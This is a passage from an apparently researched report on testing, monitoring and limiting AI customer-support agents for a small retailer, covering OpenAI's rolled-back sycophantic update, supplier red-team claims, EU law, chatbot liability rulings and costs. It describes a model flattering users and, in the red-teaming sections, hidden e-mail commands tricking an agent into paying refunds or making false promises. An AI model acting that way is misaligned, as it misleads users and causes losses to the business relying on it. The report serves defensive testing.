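Before OpenAI released the new version, the results of its stored tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

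The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the live comparison looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it also promised to tell users about small updates and their known limitations. These commitments, made within a week of the rollback, don't show how well the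 new process worked.

The retailer could easily repeat the mistake. If an update makes its agent more agreeable, the agent will probably pay doubtful claims more often, and customers will give it better ratings. A live comparison based on customer satisfaction would favour the version that loses more money. The retailer should compare how often each version makes the correct decision under its returns policy, and somebody who knows the shop should read 50 of the new version's conversations in full. If that person thinks something is wrong but can't say what, the retailer can delay the update for a few days.

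### Monitoring and rolling back

Some failures will get through anyway, and automatic monitoring misses many of them. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for other cloud services. Alarms for the AI services were false 11.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for the other services. Part of the gap may be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or on preview release. Monitoring has probably improved since then.

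Software is likely to keep struggling to spot answers that are fluent but wrong. Among serious incidents, 14.5 percent involved invalid model output, which users often noticed first.

The retailer can watch for changes in the agent's decisions by tracking figures such as the number and total value of refunds, the share of conversations passed to employees, and the share of customers who write again within two days. It needs to know how much these figures normally vary. If the agent makes an average of 16 refunds a day and customers' claims are independent, the count will be between about 8 and 24 on most days, so 20 refunds would be normal but 35 would be worth investigating. Customers also need an easy way to report bad answers to a person, because they will often notice them first.

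When something goes wrong, the quickest remedy is often to return to the previous version. In Chen and colleagues' study, faults in program code caused 21.5 percent of the serious incidents, but code changes made up only 7.6 percent of the remedies, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker ones such as rolling back. The retailer must restore the old model along with the instructions, filters and tool settings used with it, so a programmer should save them all together under one version number.

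Rolling back is hardest when a fault has gone unnoticed for a long time. In November, Microsoft could not quickly reverse its July update, so its engineers had to write a new one that restored the old behaviour. The retailer's provider may have retired the old model by the time anyone notices a fault. The retailer therefore needs a quicker measure for the first hour, such as setting the agent's refund limit to zero and sending all claims to employees.

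Restoring the old version doesn't recover refunds the agent issued by mistake or withdraw promises it made. If the log records which version handled each conversation, employees can find the customers who dealt with the faulty one and check their conversations.

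## Judging whether a system has been tested well enough

A manager who buys an AI system usually sees none of the tests, only what the seller writes about them. Suppose a software company offers the retailer a ready-made support agent to replace its own, and the brochure contains this paragraph:

> Independent experts have red-teamed our AI support agent, and it blocked 99.2 percent of attacks. We have resolved all critical findings and are certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

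All of this could be true of an agent that refunds anyone who asks, so the retailer has to find out what the testers did.

### Seven questions for the supplier

The retailer's manager sends the company seven questions and gets these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | The one on sale in March 2026 |
| Did you test the whole system or only the model? | The model with our instructions, through a chat window |
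| What kind of attacker did you assume, and how many attempts did you allow? | A dishonest customer who sends one message. We used 1,000 messages from a public collection |
| Who decided whether an attack had worked? | A language model |
| What did you find? | Eight successful attacks, one of them critical |
| What did you repair, and how did you retest it? | We changed the instructions to stop the critical attack, then sent the same message again |
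| What has changed since? | We switched to a newer model in August and added refunds in September |

The last answer weakens the claim most. The agent could not issue refunds in March, so nobody has tested whether a thief can trick it into paying one. The model is also new, so even the results for ordinary questions are out of date.

The test also left out the inbox. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming research has had the wrong priorities and should pay more attention to whole systems. Here, a test of the whole system would show whether a command hidden in an e-mail reaches the model and whether anything stops the resulting payment.

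The 99.2 percent is the share of single attack messages that failed. The messages came from a public collection, so the model's provider may well have trained the model to resist them. A real thief could also write again after a refusal. The average may also hide a weakness, for instance if all eight successful messages had the same goal. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for separate attack success rates for each route into the system and for repeated attempts, and to treat a missing answer as a risk.

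The supplier also chose which findings to call critical, and it has left seven others open. One of them might be a way to make the agent promise half-price fridges, which the supplier rated as minor because no data leaked. The retailer would have to honour or dispute those promises and might consider the flaw more serious, so it should ask for the full list of findings.

Sending the same message once more is a poor way to check whether a repair worked. An attack that works one time in five would fail a single retest 80 percent of the time even if nobody had repaired anything. It takes 14 retests to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5 percent, and the tester should try other wordings as well.

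An auditor can check a supplier's answers about its testing by picking three findings at random and following each one from the tester's notes to the repair and the retest. A supplier that no longer has the exact text of an attack can't rerun it. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a consultant's guide, similarly distinguishes a demonstration from a test. A screenshot of a jailbreak shows only that one prompt worked once, under conditions nobody recorded. Suppliers have good reason to keep successful attacks private, but they can still give dates, conditions and counts, or let the buyer read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

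### Rewriting the claim

On the evidence it has, the company could honestly write only this:

> In March 2026, consultants we hired sent 1,000 published attack messages to the model behind our support agent. A language model judged that eight had succeeded. We changed the agent's instructions to stop one of those eight. We have since replaced the model and let the agent handle refunds, and we have not tested the new version against attacks.

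No sales department would print that, so the company has to test again. A few weeks later it might be able to write:

> In October 2026, two outside testers, paid by us, spent 80 hours attacking version 4.2 of our agent, including its inbox, order lookup and refund function. They could send any number of e-mails but could not see the agent's instructions. We judged success by the payment log and the outgoing mail. The testers obtained refunds they were not owed in 3 of 12 scenarios but did not obtain any customer data. Fixed rules now block two of the three methods, and 20 new variations of each failed in a November retest. The third method, a false claim of minor damage, still works but can cost at most 15 euros per customer per year. We did not test photographs. We have not changed the agent since the retest.

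The retailer can use the new statement, even though three successes in 12 scenarios sounds much worse than 99.2 percent. It can decide whether to accept the 15 euros, and either test photographs itself or tell the agent to pass them to an employee.

How much testing is enough depends on what the agent can do. If it only answered questions about opening hours, the retailer could reasonably accept much weaker evidence. For an agent that pays out money, 80 hours of testing by two competent people is a respectable effort, but it doesn't replace measuring the failure rate on ordinary conversations.

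### What each document can support

A provider's system card helps a buyer choose between models, but the provider has not seen the supplier's instructions, inbox or refund rules. Cards also vary widely in what they disclose. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down attack success rates by task type, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave only benchmark scores, and Google's for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving the rates. The original GPT-5 card mentioned more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, which measures effort. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a buyer can look for the same breakdowns in a current card.

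In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope and number of days. Their report is good evidence of the weaknesses they found, but weaker evidence that no others exist. Many tests concentrate on conventional software, such as logins, servers and outdated components. This is useful because an attacker may not need to fool the model, but the retailer should check whether the scope included sending the agent hidden instructions. Suppliers often hand over only a one-page summary, while the full report has the scope, the dates and the list of open findings.

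ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's work on AI. Before issuing a certificate, an outside body checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its own work. The outside body doesn't attack the product or measure how often the product fails. A company could follow its procedures perfectly and still have seven open findings that a manager has signed off. The certificate does make it more likely that somebody at the company can answer the seven questions. The buyer should check that the certificate is still valid and covers the right product, because a company can have just one part of its business certified.

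An independent audit can be stronger than any of these if the auditor sees the logs and chooses which cases to examine. Its value also depends on the question the auditor had to answer, since confirming that a company followed its testing policy doesn't show that the policy is good. The audited company normally pays for the audit, which doesn't make it worthless, but a buyer should ask whether the company could have withheld an unfavourable report.

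### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its testing duties on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it might become so if the retailer also used it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

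The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to keep the analysis up to date for as long as the system exists. The provider must reduce these risks to an acceptable level, so the law does not require a system that never fails. The shop's own losses from double refunds fall outside these categories of risk.

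Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market. A threshold might be a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. By the rule of three, a provider needs 300 tests without a failure to support that, or about 470 if its plan allows for one failure. It has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests whenever the result is disappointing gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

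The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which gives buyers a figure to check. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They may use redundancy for this, including backup or fail-safe plans, but no method is prescribed, so a provider doesn't necessarily need a second model. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to change what it does by exploiting its weaknesses, which presumably includes prompt injection.

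None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So even in 2028, a buyer can't assume that a high-risk product has been through these tests.

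The EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The duty began in August 2025, and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It concerns large-scale dangers to public health, safety or society, so a provider can comply fully without testing for smaller failures, such as a model giving away a company's products.

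The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties that deployers of high-risk systems will have. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they suspect that the system endangers people, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Article 26 does not require deployers to attack or test the system themselves. However, Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that a deployer can also count as the provider of a high-risk system. A retailer that turned its own refund agent into a credit checker could therefore acquire the testing duties too.

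For now, the retailer's obligations under the Act are light. It must take measures to help its staff understand the AI they work with, a duty that the Omnibus softened. Since August 2026, the transparency rules have also required the provider of a chatbot to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The retailer assembled its own agent, so it should assume that this duty applies to it.

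Recent American state laws on frontier AI do not apply to companies like the retailer. Illinois passed the strictest of them in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law covers companies that train frontier models and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. From 2028 these large developers must pay for an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini writes that the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. Such frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a good audit result will be reassuring about the developer but will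 not show whether an agent built on its model pays the right refunds.

### Who answers for a chatbot's mistakes

A deployer with no duty to test may still have to pay for its system's errors. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

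In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

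The amount is small, and the ruling carries little legal weight. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *CBA National*, says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court. The decision also leaves open whether careful testing would have protected the airline, which told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show test results, quick repairs and regular monitoring could at least have argued that it took reasonable care.

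Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since reached a similar result. On 12 May 2026, it ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) explains that they were doctors but did not hold those titles. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and treated its answers as the clinic's own conduct. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the false statements. Because the case concerned such an order and not damages, proof of careful testing would probably have helped the clinic less than it might have helped Air Canada. The judgment was not yet final in June, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the clinic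 may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Later in May, the Munich court LG München I (2026) held a search engine's operator directly liable for false AI-generated summaries about companies, again because the summaries counted as the operator's own content.

A Chinese court decided the other way in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim against the company that developed and ran the chatbot, and that the judgment is final. The user had to show fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The outcomes may differ partly because the Chinese case concerned a general chatbot's answer, whereas Air Canada and the clinic had used a machine to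 communicate with their customers about their own business, as the retailer does.

If the retailer's agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a dryer but the policy allows 14, it is usually safest to accept the return and correct the agent. Linking to the real policy under the answer may not help, since Air Canada's chatbot did that and the airline still lost to Moffatt. The retailer should keep its own record of every conversation, because the customer may have a screenshot, as Moffatt did. Whether the retailer can recover the money from the model's provider depends on their contract, and a shop with 40 employees will normally have signed the provider's standard terms.

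## Why smaller organisations often lack the resources

Testing an AI agent takes much the same work for a small shop as for an airline, but the shop has far fewer customers to spread the cost over. The shop also lacks things it can't easily buy, such as enough conversations to learn from or the bargaining power to change a contract.

### What each practice costs

Predicting failures mostly takes staff time, about 30 hours for the lung radiotherapy analysis and 50 for the training programme. The prices suppliers charge public bodies on the British government's online marketplace indicate roughly what outside help costs. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026), one supplier's price list for general security risk assessments, gives prices of £4,875 for five days and £19,500 for twenty. Hiring a consultant would still take staff time, because the retailer's employees would have to explain how refunds work.

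AI red-teaming needs scarcer skills than ordinary penetration testing and costs more. One supplier's *Services Rate Card* (2026) lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than its ordinary penetration testing. Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) gives £1,000 to £1,350 a day for AI red-teaming and £900 to £1,150 for ordinary tests. Faculty, a British AI company, lists AI safety work that includes red-teaming at £700 to £3,000 a day. These are list prices, so some buyers will pay less. Razorthorn considers discounts for large orders, but these won't help an organisation that needs a single test. A larger buyer, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed a £160,750 contract in 2024 for human experts to red-team AI models, enough for about 100 days at £1,600 a day.

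Model usage fees are harder to predict. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers spent about 40,000 dollars on 21,730 test runs of AI agents. Repeating every run eight times to measure consistency would have cost about 320,000 dollars. Testing one agent on all 50 tasks of a simulated airline help desk cost between 31 cents and 180 dollars, depending on the model and the software around it. The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists a cost of 11.36 dollars for an agent built on a small OpenAI model from April 2025, or about 23 cents a conversation. More expensive agents aren't necessarily better. In a test of web browsing, one agent completed 40 percent of the tasks for 1,577 dollars and another completed 42 percent for 171 dollars.

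Using a model to grade the answers adds to the cost. In a benchmark where agents try to reproduce research papers, running the agent cost about $400 per paper. Grading the result cost $66 with a small model and about $830 with a larger one. ContextQA's *Real cost of AI agent evaluation* also warns that the grader can cost more to run than the agent. It puts the cost of evaluation at a few thousand dollars a year for a small agent and tens of thousands for a complex one, though this is a vendor's estimate.

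The table below gives a rough budget for the retailer's first year. It assumes that an employee's hour costs 40 euros, a freelance programmer's day 700 euros, an outside specialist's day 1,500 euros and a test conversation 0.25 euros.

| Item | Work | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 40 hours of employees' time | 1,600 |
| Test cases | 300 cases, each taking two employees ten minutes | 4,000 |
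| Test copy of the system | 10 programmer days | 7,000 |
| Model usage fees | Four rounds of 300 cases, with six runs of each case | 1,800 |
| Backup model from a second provider | 5 programmer days to connect it and adapt the instructions | 3,500 |
| Red-teaming | 20 specialist days | 30,000 |
| Repairs | 5 programmer days | 3,500 |
| Retest | 2 specialist days | 3,000 |

The total is 54,400 euros, about what the retailer would pay a full-time employee for eight months. The red team accounts for more than half of it. The figure for usage fees is the least certain. The same 7,200 conversations would cost about 45 dollars at the lowest price in the airline test and about 26,000 dollars at the highest. The retailer should therefore run a few dozen tests and check the bill before planning the rest.

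The second year would be cheaper, because the test copy and most of the test cases would already exist. But a new model from the provider would require more test rounds and probably more repairs.

### Why small organisations pay more per conversation

None of the amounts in the table depends directly on how many customers write to the retailer. A team analysing the refund function fills in the same rows whether the agent handles 5,000 conversations a month or 5 million, and 300 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate in both cases.

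The assumed 30,000-euro red-team engagement adds 0.50 euros to the cost of each of the retailer's 60,000 conversations a year. That amount would pay for 45 seconds of an employee's time. A company with 60 million conversations a year would pay only 0.0005 euros per conversation for the same engagement.

Unlike the costs in the table, the cost of human review grows with traffic. If a checking model flags 315 conversations a month and an employee spends two minutes on each, the retailer pays about 5,000 euros a year, or 8 cents per conversation when averaged over all its conversations. A company with a thousand times as many conversations would pay about 5 million euros. The costs in the table would then make up about 1 percent of the large company's total cost, but more than 90 percent of the retailer's.

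In practice, the large company would need to test more. A failure rate of 1 percent would give it 50,000 bad conversations a month, compared with the retailer's 50. To be confident of having no more than 50 itself, it would need to show that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 tests without a failure. Its agent would probably also handle more products and languages. But even if it spent 100 times as much as the retailer on everything in the table, it would pay only a tenth as much per conversation.

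The benefits of testing grow with traffic too. Suppose a red team finds a flaw that costs an average of one cent per conversation. Fixing it would save the large company 600,000 euros a year, so the 30,000-euro engagement would pay for itself in less than three weeks. The retailer would save 600 euros a year and need 50 years to recover the same cost. A cheap loan wouldn't change this, so a small firm may have good business reasons to decide against a full red-team exercise.

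A retailer with few customers loses little when its AI agent fails, but that doesn't make the agent any safer for each customer. A customer whose dryer is smoking is in the same danger whichever company she writes to, and a less thoroughly tested agent is more likely to miss her message.

### What surveys show about small firms

Small firms are adopting AI quickly but falling further behind large ones. According to the International Council for Small Business (ICSB), the share of small firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 7 percent in 2023 to 17.5 percent in 2025, while the share of large firms rose from 30.4 to 52.1 percent. In Ireland, 17.2 percent of small enterprises and 57.7 percent of large ones used AI in 2025, according to the country's statistics office, the CSO. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) cites a Eurostat figure that about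 20 percent of EU enterprises with at least ten employees use AI.

OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* gives a higher figure. In a representative survey of over 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in seven countries in late 2024, 31 percent used generative AI. The survey counted a firm as a user if the respondent or a colleague used such a tool, which may explain part of the difference. Half of the firms that didn't use generative AI gave a lack of skills as a reason. Among those that did, a third or fewer trained their staff, set internal guidelines or looked into the legal questions.

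Few small firms use AI for anything as ambitious as the retailer's agent. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,018 firms in 12 OECD countries. Of those that used AI, 76 percent were "novices", mostly meaning that they used ready-made tools for isolated tasks. Under 4 percent had deployed AI agents. A firm that only uses a chatbot to draft advertisements has little need for a red team, so low rates of testing don't always indicate neglect.

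Basic security is often missing as well. In the same survey, 46 percent of firms had minimal digital security measures or none, and only 7 percent had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. The most common obstacles to using digital tools were maintenance costs (39 percent) and a lack of time for training (38 percent). About one firm in five used generative AI to make up for missing digital skills. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers reached firms through online platforms and two-thirds of the firms were Japanese, although the averages weight each country equally. Firms that sell online are probably more comfortable with technology than most, so the true figures for security may be worse.

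The closest official figures on testing come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers 2,112 British businesses of all sizes. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24 percent had security practices to manage AI's risks, and 31 percent had no plans to introduce any. Only 13 percent of all businesses had carried out a penetration test in the previous year, and most of those tests presumably did not involve AI.

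The share of small businesses that assessed their cyber security risks also fell from 48 to 41 percent in a year, undoing the previous year's improvement. A third of small businesses trained staff in cyber security, compared with 84 percent of large ones. Training in AI security appears to be rarer still. In a commercial survey of 250 sole traders and small business owners by the price comparison site Moneysupermarket, 10 percent said they trained staff in it (Clark, 2026, *SMEs fall short on AI cybersecurity training despite rising risks*).

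### Shortages that money alone does not cure

Even with 54,400 euros to spend, the retailer might have nobody whose job is to spend it well. When DSIT and the Home Office asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security, small businesses most often put forward a general office manager, and very few had anyone in an IT role for this. At four in ten large businesses, the person was an IT director or another IT specialist.

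CSET's *Key Takeaways Harmonizing AI Guidance* describes how its researchers collected more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports and condensed them into 258. Spending an hour on each of the 258 would take one person more than six weeks of full-time work, before any testing. CSET found that most such guidance claims to suit every organisation but implicitly assumes abundant resources, and it admits that even its own comprehensive version is probably a burden for small and medium-sized firms. In these firms, the person in charge of AI usually also handles risk management, compliance and ethics, which a large company can divide among several departments.

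In the British survey, 64 percent of small businesses had an outside cyber security provider, compared with 42 percent of large businesses. Hiring a provider makes up for some of the missing skill, but it can leave nobody in the firm able to judge the provider's work. The head of one small business told the researchers that the IT provider "has the final say". A provider can find out that the agent pays for scratched kettles without asking for a photograph, but only somebody who knows the shop can decide whether that matters.

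The retailer also has too little traffic to see rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would happen about six times a year, with a 61 percent chance of not happening at all in the first month. A company with 60 million conversations a year would have about 16 such failures a day. The retailer would need about two years and nine months to collect as many, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times.

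The same difference affects how quickly each company notices a change. If an update doubled the rate of this failure, the large company's daily count would rise from about 16 to about 33, and it would notice within a day or two if it was counting. The retailer would go from one failure every two months to one a month, and might take a year to suspect anything. The retailer can buy more test conversations, but those cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

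A third shortage is access. The retailer can't inspect the internals of the model it rents, which rules out some methods for estimating rare failures. It could download an open model instead, but would then need staff who know how to examine it. Large companies that rent their models have the same problem, so size is only part of the reason.

The provider also knows much more about attacks, because it sees attempts against many of its customers while each customer sees only its own. The retailer can't count on other victims to tell it about the rest. Of the British businesses that had identified a breach or attack, only 40 percent reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation.

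Finally, a small customer can rarely negotiate. At 0.25 euros per conversation, the retailer would pay its provider 15,000 euros a year. A company with a thousand times the traffic would pay 15 million euros at the same rate, and could reasonably ask for advance notice of model changes, access to incident reports or a share of any losses. The retailer can accept the standard terms or go to another provider, whose terms may be similar.

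The problem extends beyond AI. A medium-sized British wholesale or retail business told the researchers that its new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An employee had raised this during the installation, but the firm adopted the product anyway. In the same survey, 41 percent of large businesses required their suppliers to hold a security certificate or accreditation, compared with 11 percent of all businesses. Small firms were also less likely to have formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers (22 percent, against 48 percent of large firms). A small firm may see little point in a review if it can't get the supplier to change anything.

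### How far free tools and small size help

The main testing tools are free, so the retailer's budget includes no software licences, but it still comes to 54,400 euros, nearly all for people's time. A free tool saves a programmer from writing attack software, which may save a few days of work. It can't identify which refunds are wrong, and somebody still has to set it up, read the results and fix the problems it finds.

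Automation could eventually help more by replacing some of the specialists' work. OpenAI's GPT-Red found successful attacks in far more scenarios than human testers did, but only OpenAI can use it. If a similar tool went on sale at a low price, the largest item in the budget would shrink. For now, human testing seems to be getting more expensive, though the evidence is one supplier's prices, which don't establish a trend. Its *Services Rate Card* (2024) listed ordinary penetration testing at £1,000 a day and red-teaming at £1,600. In 2026 it charges £1,200 and £1,800.

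Hugging Face argues that evaluating AI is becoming more expensive. Researchers can often cut a set of simple questions to a hundredth of its size and still rank models in nearly the same order. They have cut the cost of testing agents only to between a half and a third, or slightly less, because each test is a long series of steps that can go differently every time. This is a serious problem for academics who want to compare many leading models on hard tasks. It matters less to the retailer, which has one agent with short conversations and can choose a cheap model. At the prices quoted in the article, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per word read as Gemini 2.0 Flash, though cheap models can be easier to fool.

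Small firms may also be less exposed. In the British survey, 46 percent of small businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 69 percent of large ones, and 24 percent had been victims of cyber crime, compared with 48 percent. Large companies have more employees to receive fraudulent e-mails, and probably notice more of the attacks they get. Most businesses said their worst incident cost them nothing or very little. The costliest 5 percent of these incidents cost at least £4,000 among micro and small businesses and at least £10,000 among medium and large ones.

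These figures mainly concern phishing, so they are weak evidence about attacks on AI agents. A thief who finds a trick that works on a popular model can try it on hundreds of small shops with little extra effort, much as one participant's template worked on nine models in Gray Swan's competition. If the retailer is less exposed to attack, it has good reason to spend less on testing, but it still lacks skill, data and bargaining power.

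Short lines of communication are a more useful advantage. CSET points out that small organisations tend to know their customers and employees personally and can change things quickly, and that their leaders can see more of what is going on. If a customer rings to complain about a delivery date that the AI agent invented, the employee who answers can tell the manager, who can have the agent's instructions changed that afternoon.

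Reading conversations by hand partly makes up for the lack of traffic. In less than an hour a day, an employee can read 25 conversations at two minutes each, which is about 15 percent of everything the retailer's agent writes. A company with 60 million conversations a year would need about 100 full-time readers to cover the same share. Reading reveals common mistakes and odd behaviour early, but not failures that haven't happened yet. It also works only if the manager gives an employee time to do it.

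Large companies with red teams still fail, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and Microsoft with its e-mail outage. A large supplier's budget therefore doesn't guarantee that its systems will work, though testing isn't necessarily a waste of money, because nobody can see how many other failures those companies prevented. The retailer rents its model from such a company, so it will have to deal with some of that company's failures as well as its own.

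## What a small organisation can do with limited means

A small firm should set limits on an AI agent before testing it, because a cap on what the agent can pay out also caps the loss from failures that no test has found. The firm can then focus its tests on what the limits still allow.

The plan below would take 120 hours, or 15 working days, spread over about two months. The retailer's employees would work nine of those days and a freelance programmer six. At the rates assumed for the full programme, the programmer and the model fees would cost 4,550 euros and the employees' time 2,880 euros. The total of 7,430 euros is about a seventh of the 54,400 euros for the full programme, mainly because the plan leaves out the outside red team.

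| Step | Hours | Outlay in euros | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to deploy | 6 | 0 | A simpler change would do most of the job, or nobody has time to look after the agent |
| Limit what the agent can reach and do | 24 | 1,750 | A limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions |
| Read the provider's evidence and terms | 6 | 0 | The provider publishes nothing about hidden instructions, or may use customers' data for its own purposes |
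| List the likely failures | 12 | 0 | A failure could injure someone and no rule or person would catch it |
| Test on the shop's own cases | 36 | 1,200 | The agent pays the wrong person, reveals another customer's data or misses a danger, even once |
| Attack with free tools | 16 | 900 | An attack gets past a limit |
| Arrange a human fallback | 8 | 350 | Employees can't switch the agent off and answer a day's e-mail |
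| Release in stages | 12 | 350 | A serious error reaches a customer |

A "stop" means that the retailer solves the problem before continuing. If the allotted hours run out first, the retailer removes the function that causes the problem, for example by letting the agent answer questions but not pay refunds.

### Whether to deploy at all

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a process that has little value. Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's 5,000 monthly conversations are about where an order is. A tracking link in the dispatch e-mail would answer most of these without the risk of someone manipulating an agent into paying a refund.

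An agent that pays out money and reads home addresses is hard to call low-risk. The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so a shop may reasonably accept more risk than they recommend. A shop that took a cautious view of their advice would still limit the agent to answering questions and preparing refunds for employees to send.

Whether the agent is worth using depends largely on the number of conversations. At five minutes each, the other 3,000 conversations take employees 250 hours a month, which costs 10,000 euros. If the agent handled half of them, the plan would pay for itself in less than two months, even after model fees. A shop with 200 conversations a month would need about a year to recover the cost, even if the agent handled every one, and should probably leave the work to people.

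CSET stresses that deciding a firm isn't ready for AI is not a failure, and cites early research indicating that small businesses gain substantially from letting others adopt it first. One likely reason is that newer models tend to be harder to fool.

Even if the retailer decides against an agent, its employees may still use AI on their own. CSET cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75 percent of employees used AI at work, mostly without their employer's clearance or guidance. The retailer therefore needs a page of rules in any case, for example that nobody may paste customers' addresses into a private chatbot account.

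### What limits are worth

Suppose the retailer's payment account holds 60,000 euros, and the agent makes 16 refunds on a normal day. Ten of them are for 50 euros or less and total about 250 euros. The table shows what the retailer could lose in one day if an attacker fully controlled what the model writes.

| Limits | Worst loss in a day |
|---|---|
| None | 60,000 euros, possibly in a single payment |
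| 200 euros per refund | 34,000 euros if all 170 conversations end in a wrong refund, and more if the attacker sends extra e-mails |
| 200 euros per refund, an employee's approval above 50 euros, and a daily total of 500 euros for payments without approval | 500 euros, if the employee rejects every false claim |

The 200-euro cap doesn't limit the number of refunds, so an attacker who got 300 of them would still empty the account. The limit on the daily total prevents this, provided that the payment program stays blocked until an employee has checked the day's refunds. If the program restarted automatically at midnight, an attack on a Friday evening could cost 2,000 euros by Monday morning.

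Approving six larger refunds a day takes an employee about 12 minutes, which costs the retailer 240 euros a month. Employees also make mistakes. If 20 false claims for 200 euros each arrived on one day and the employee approved a quarter of them, the retailer would lose another 1,000 euros.

A stop based on the daily total also does little against a patient thief. Someone who took 100 euros a day would rarely trigger it but would cost the retailer 36,500 euros in a year. Sending refunds only to the original card makes this much harder, because a thief would need a real order for every payment. An employee should still compare each month's refunds with the returned goods.

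Least privilege applies to data as well, so the order database should release only the sender's own orders. This limit works only if the mail server checks for forged senders.

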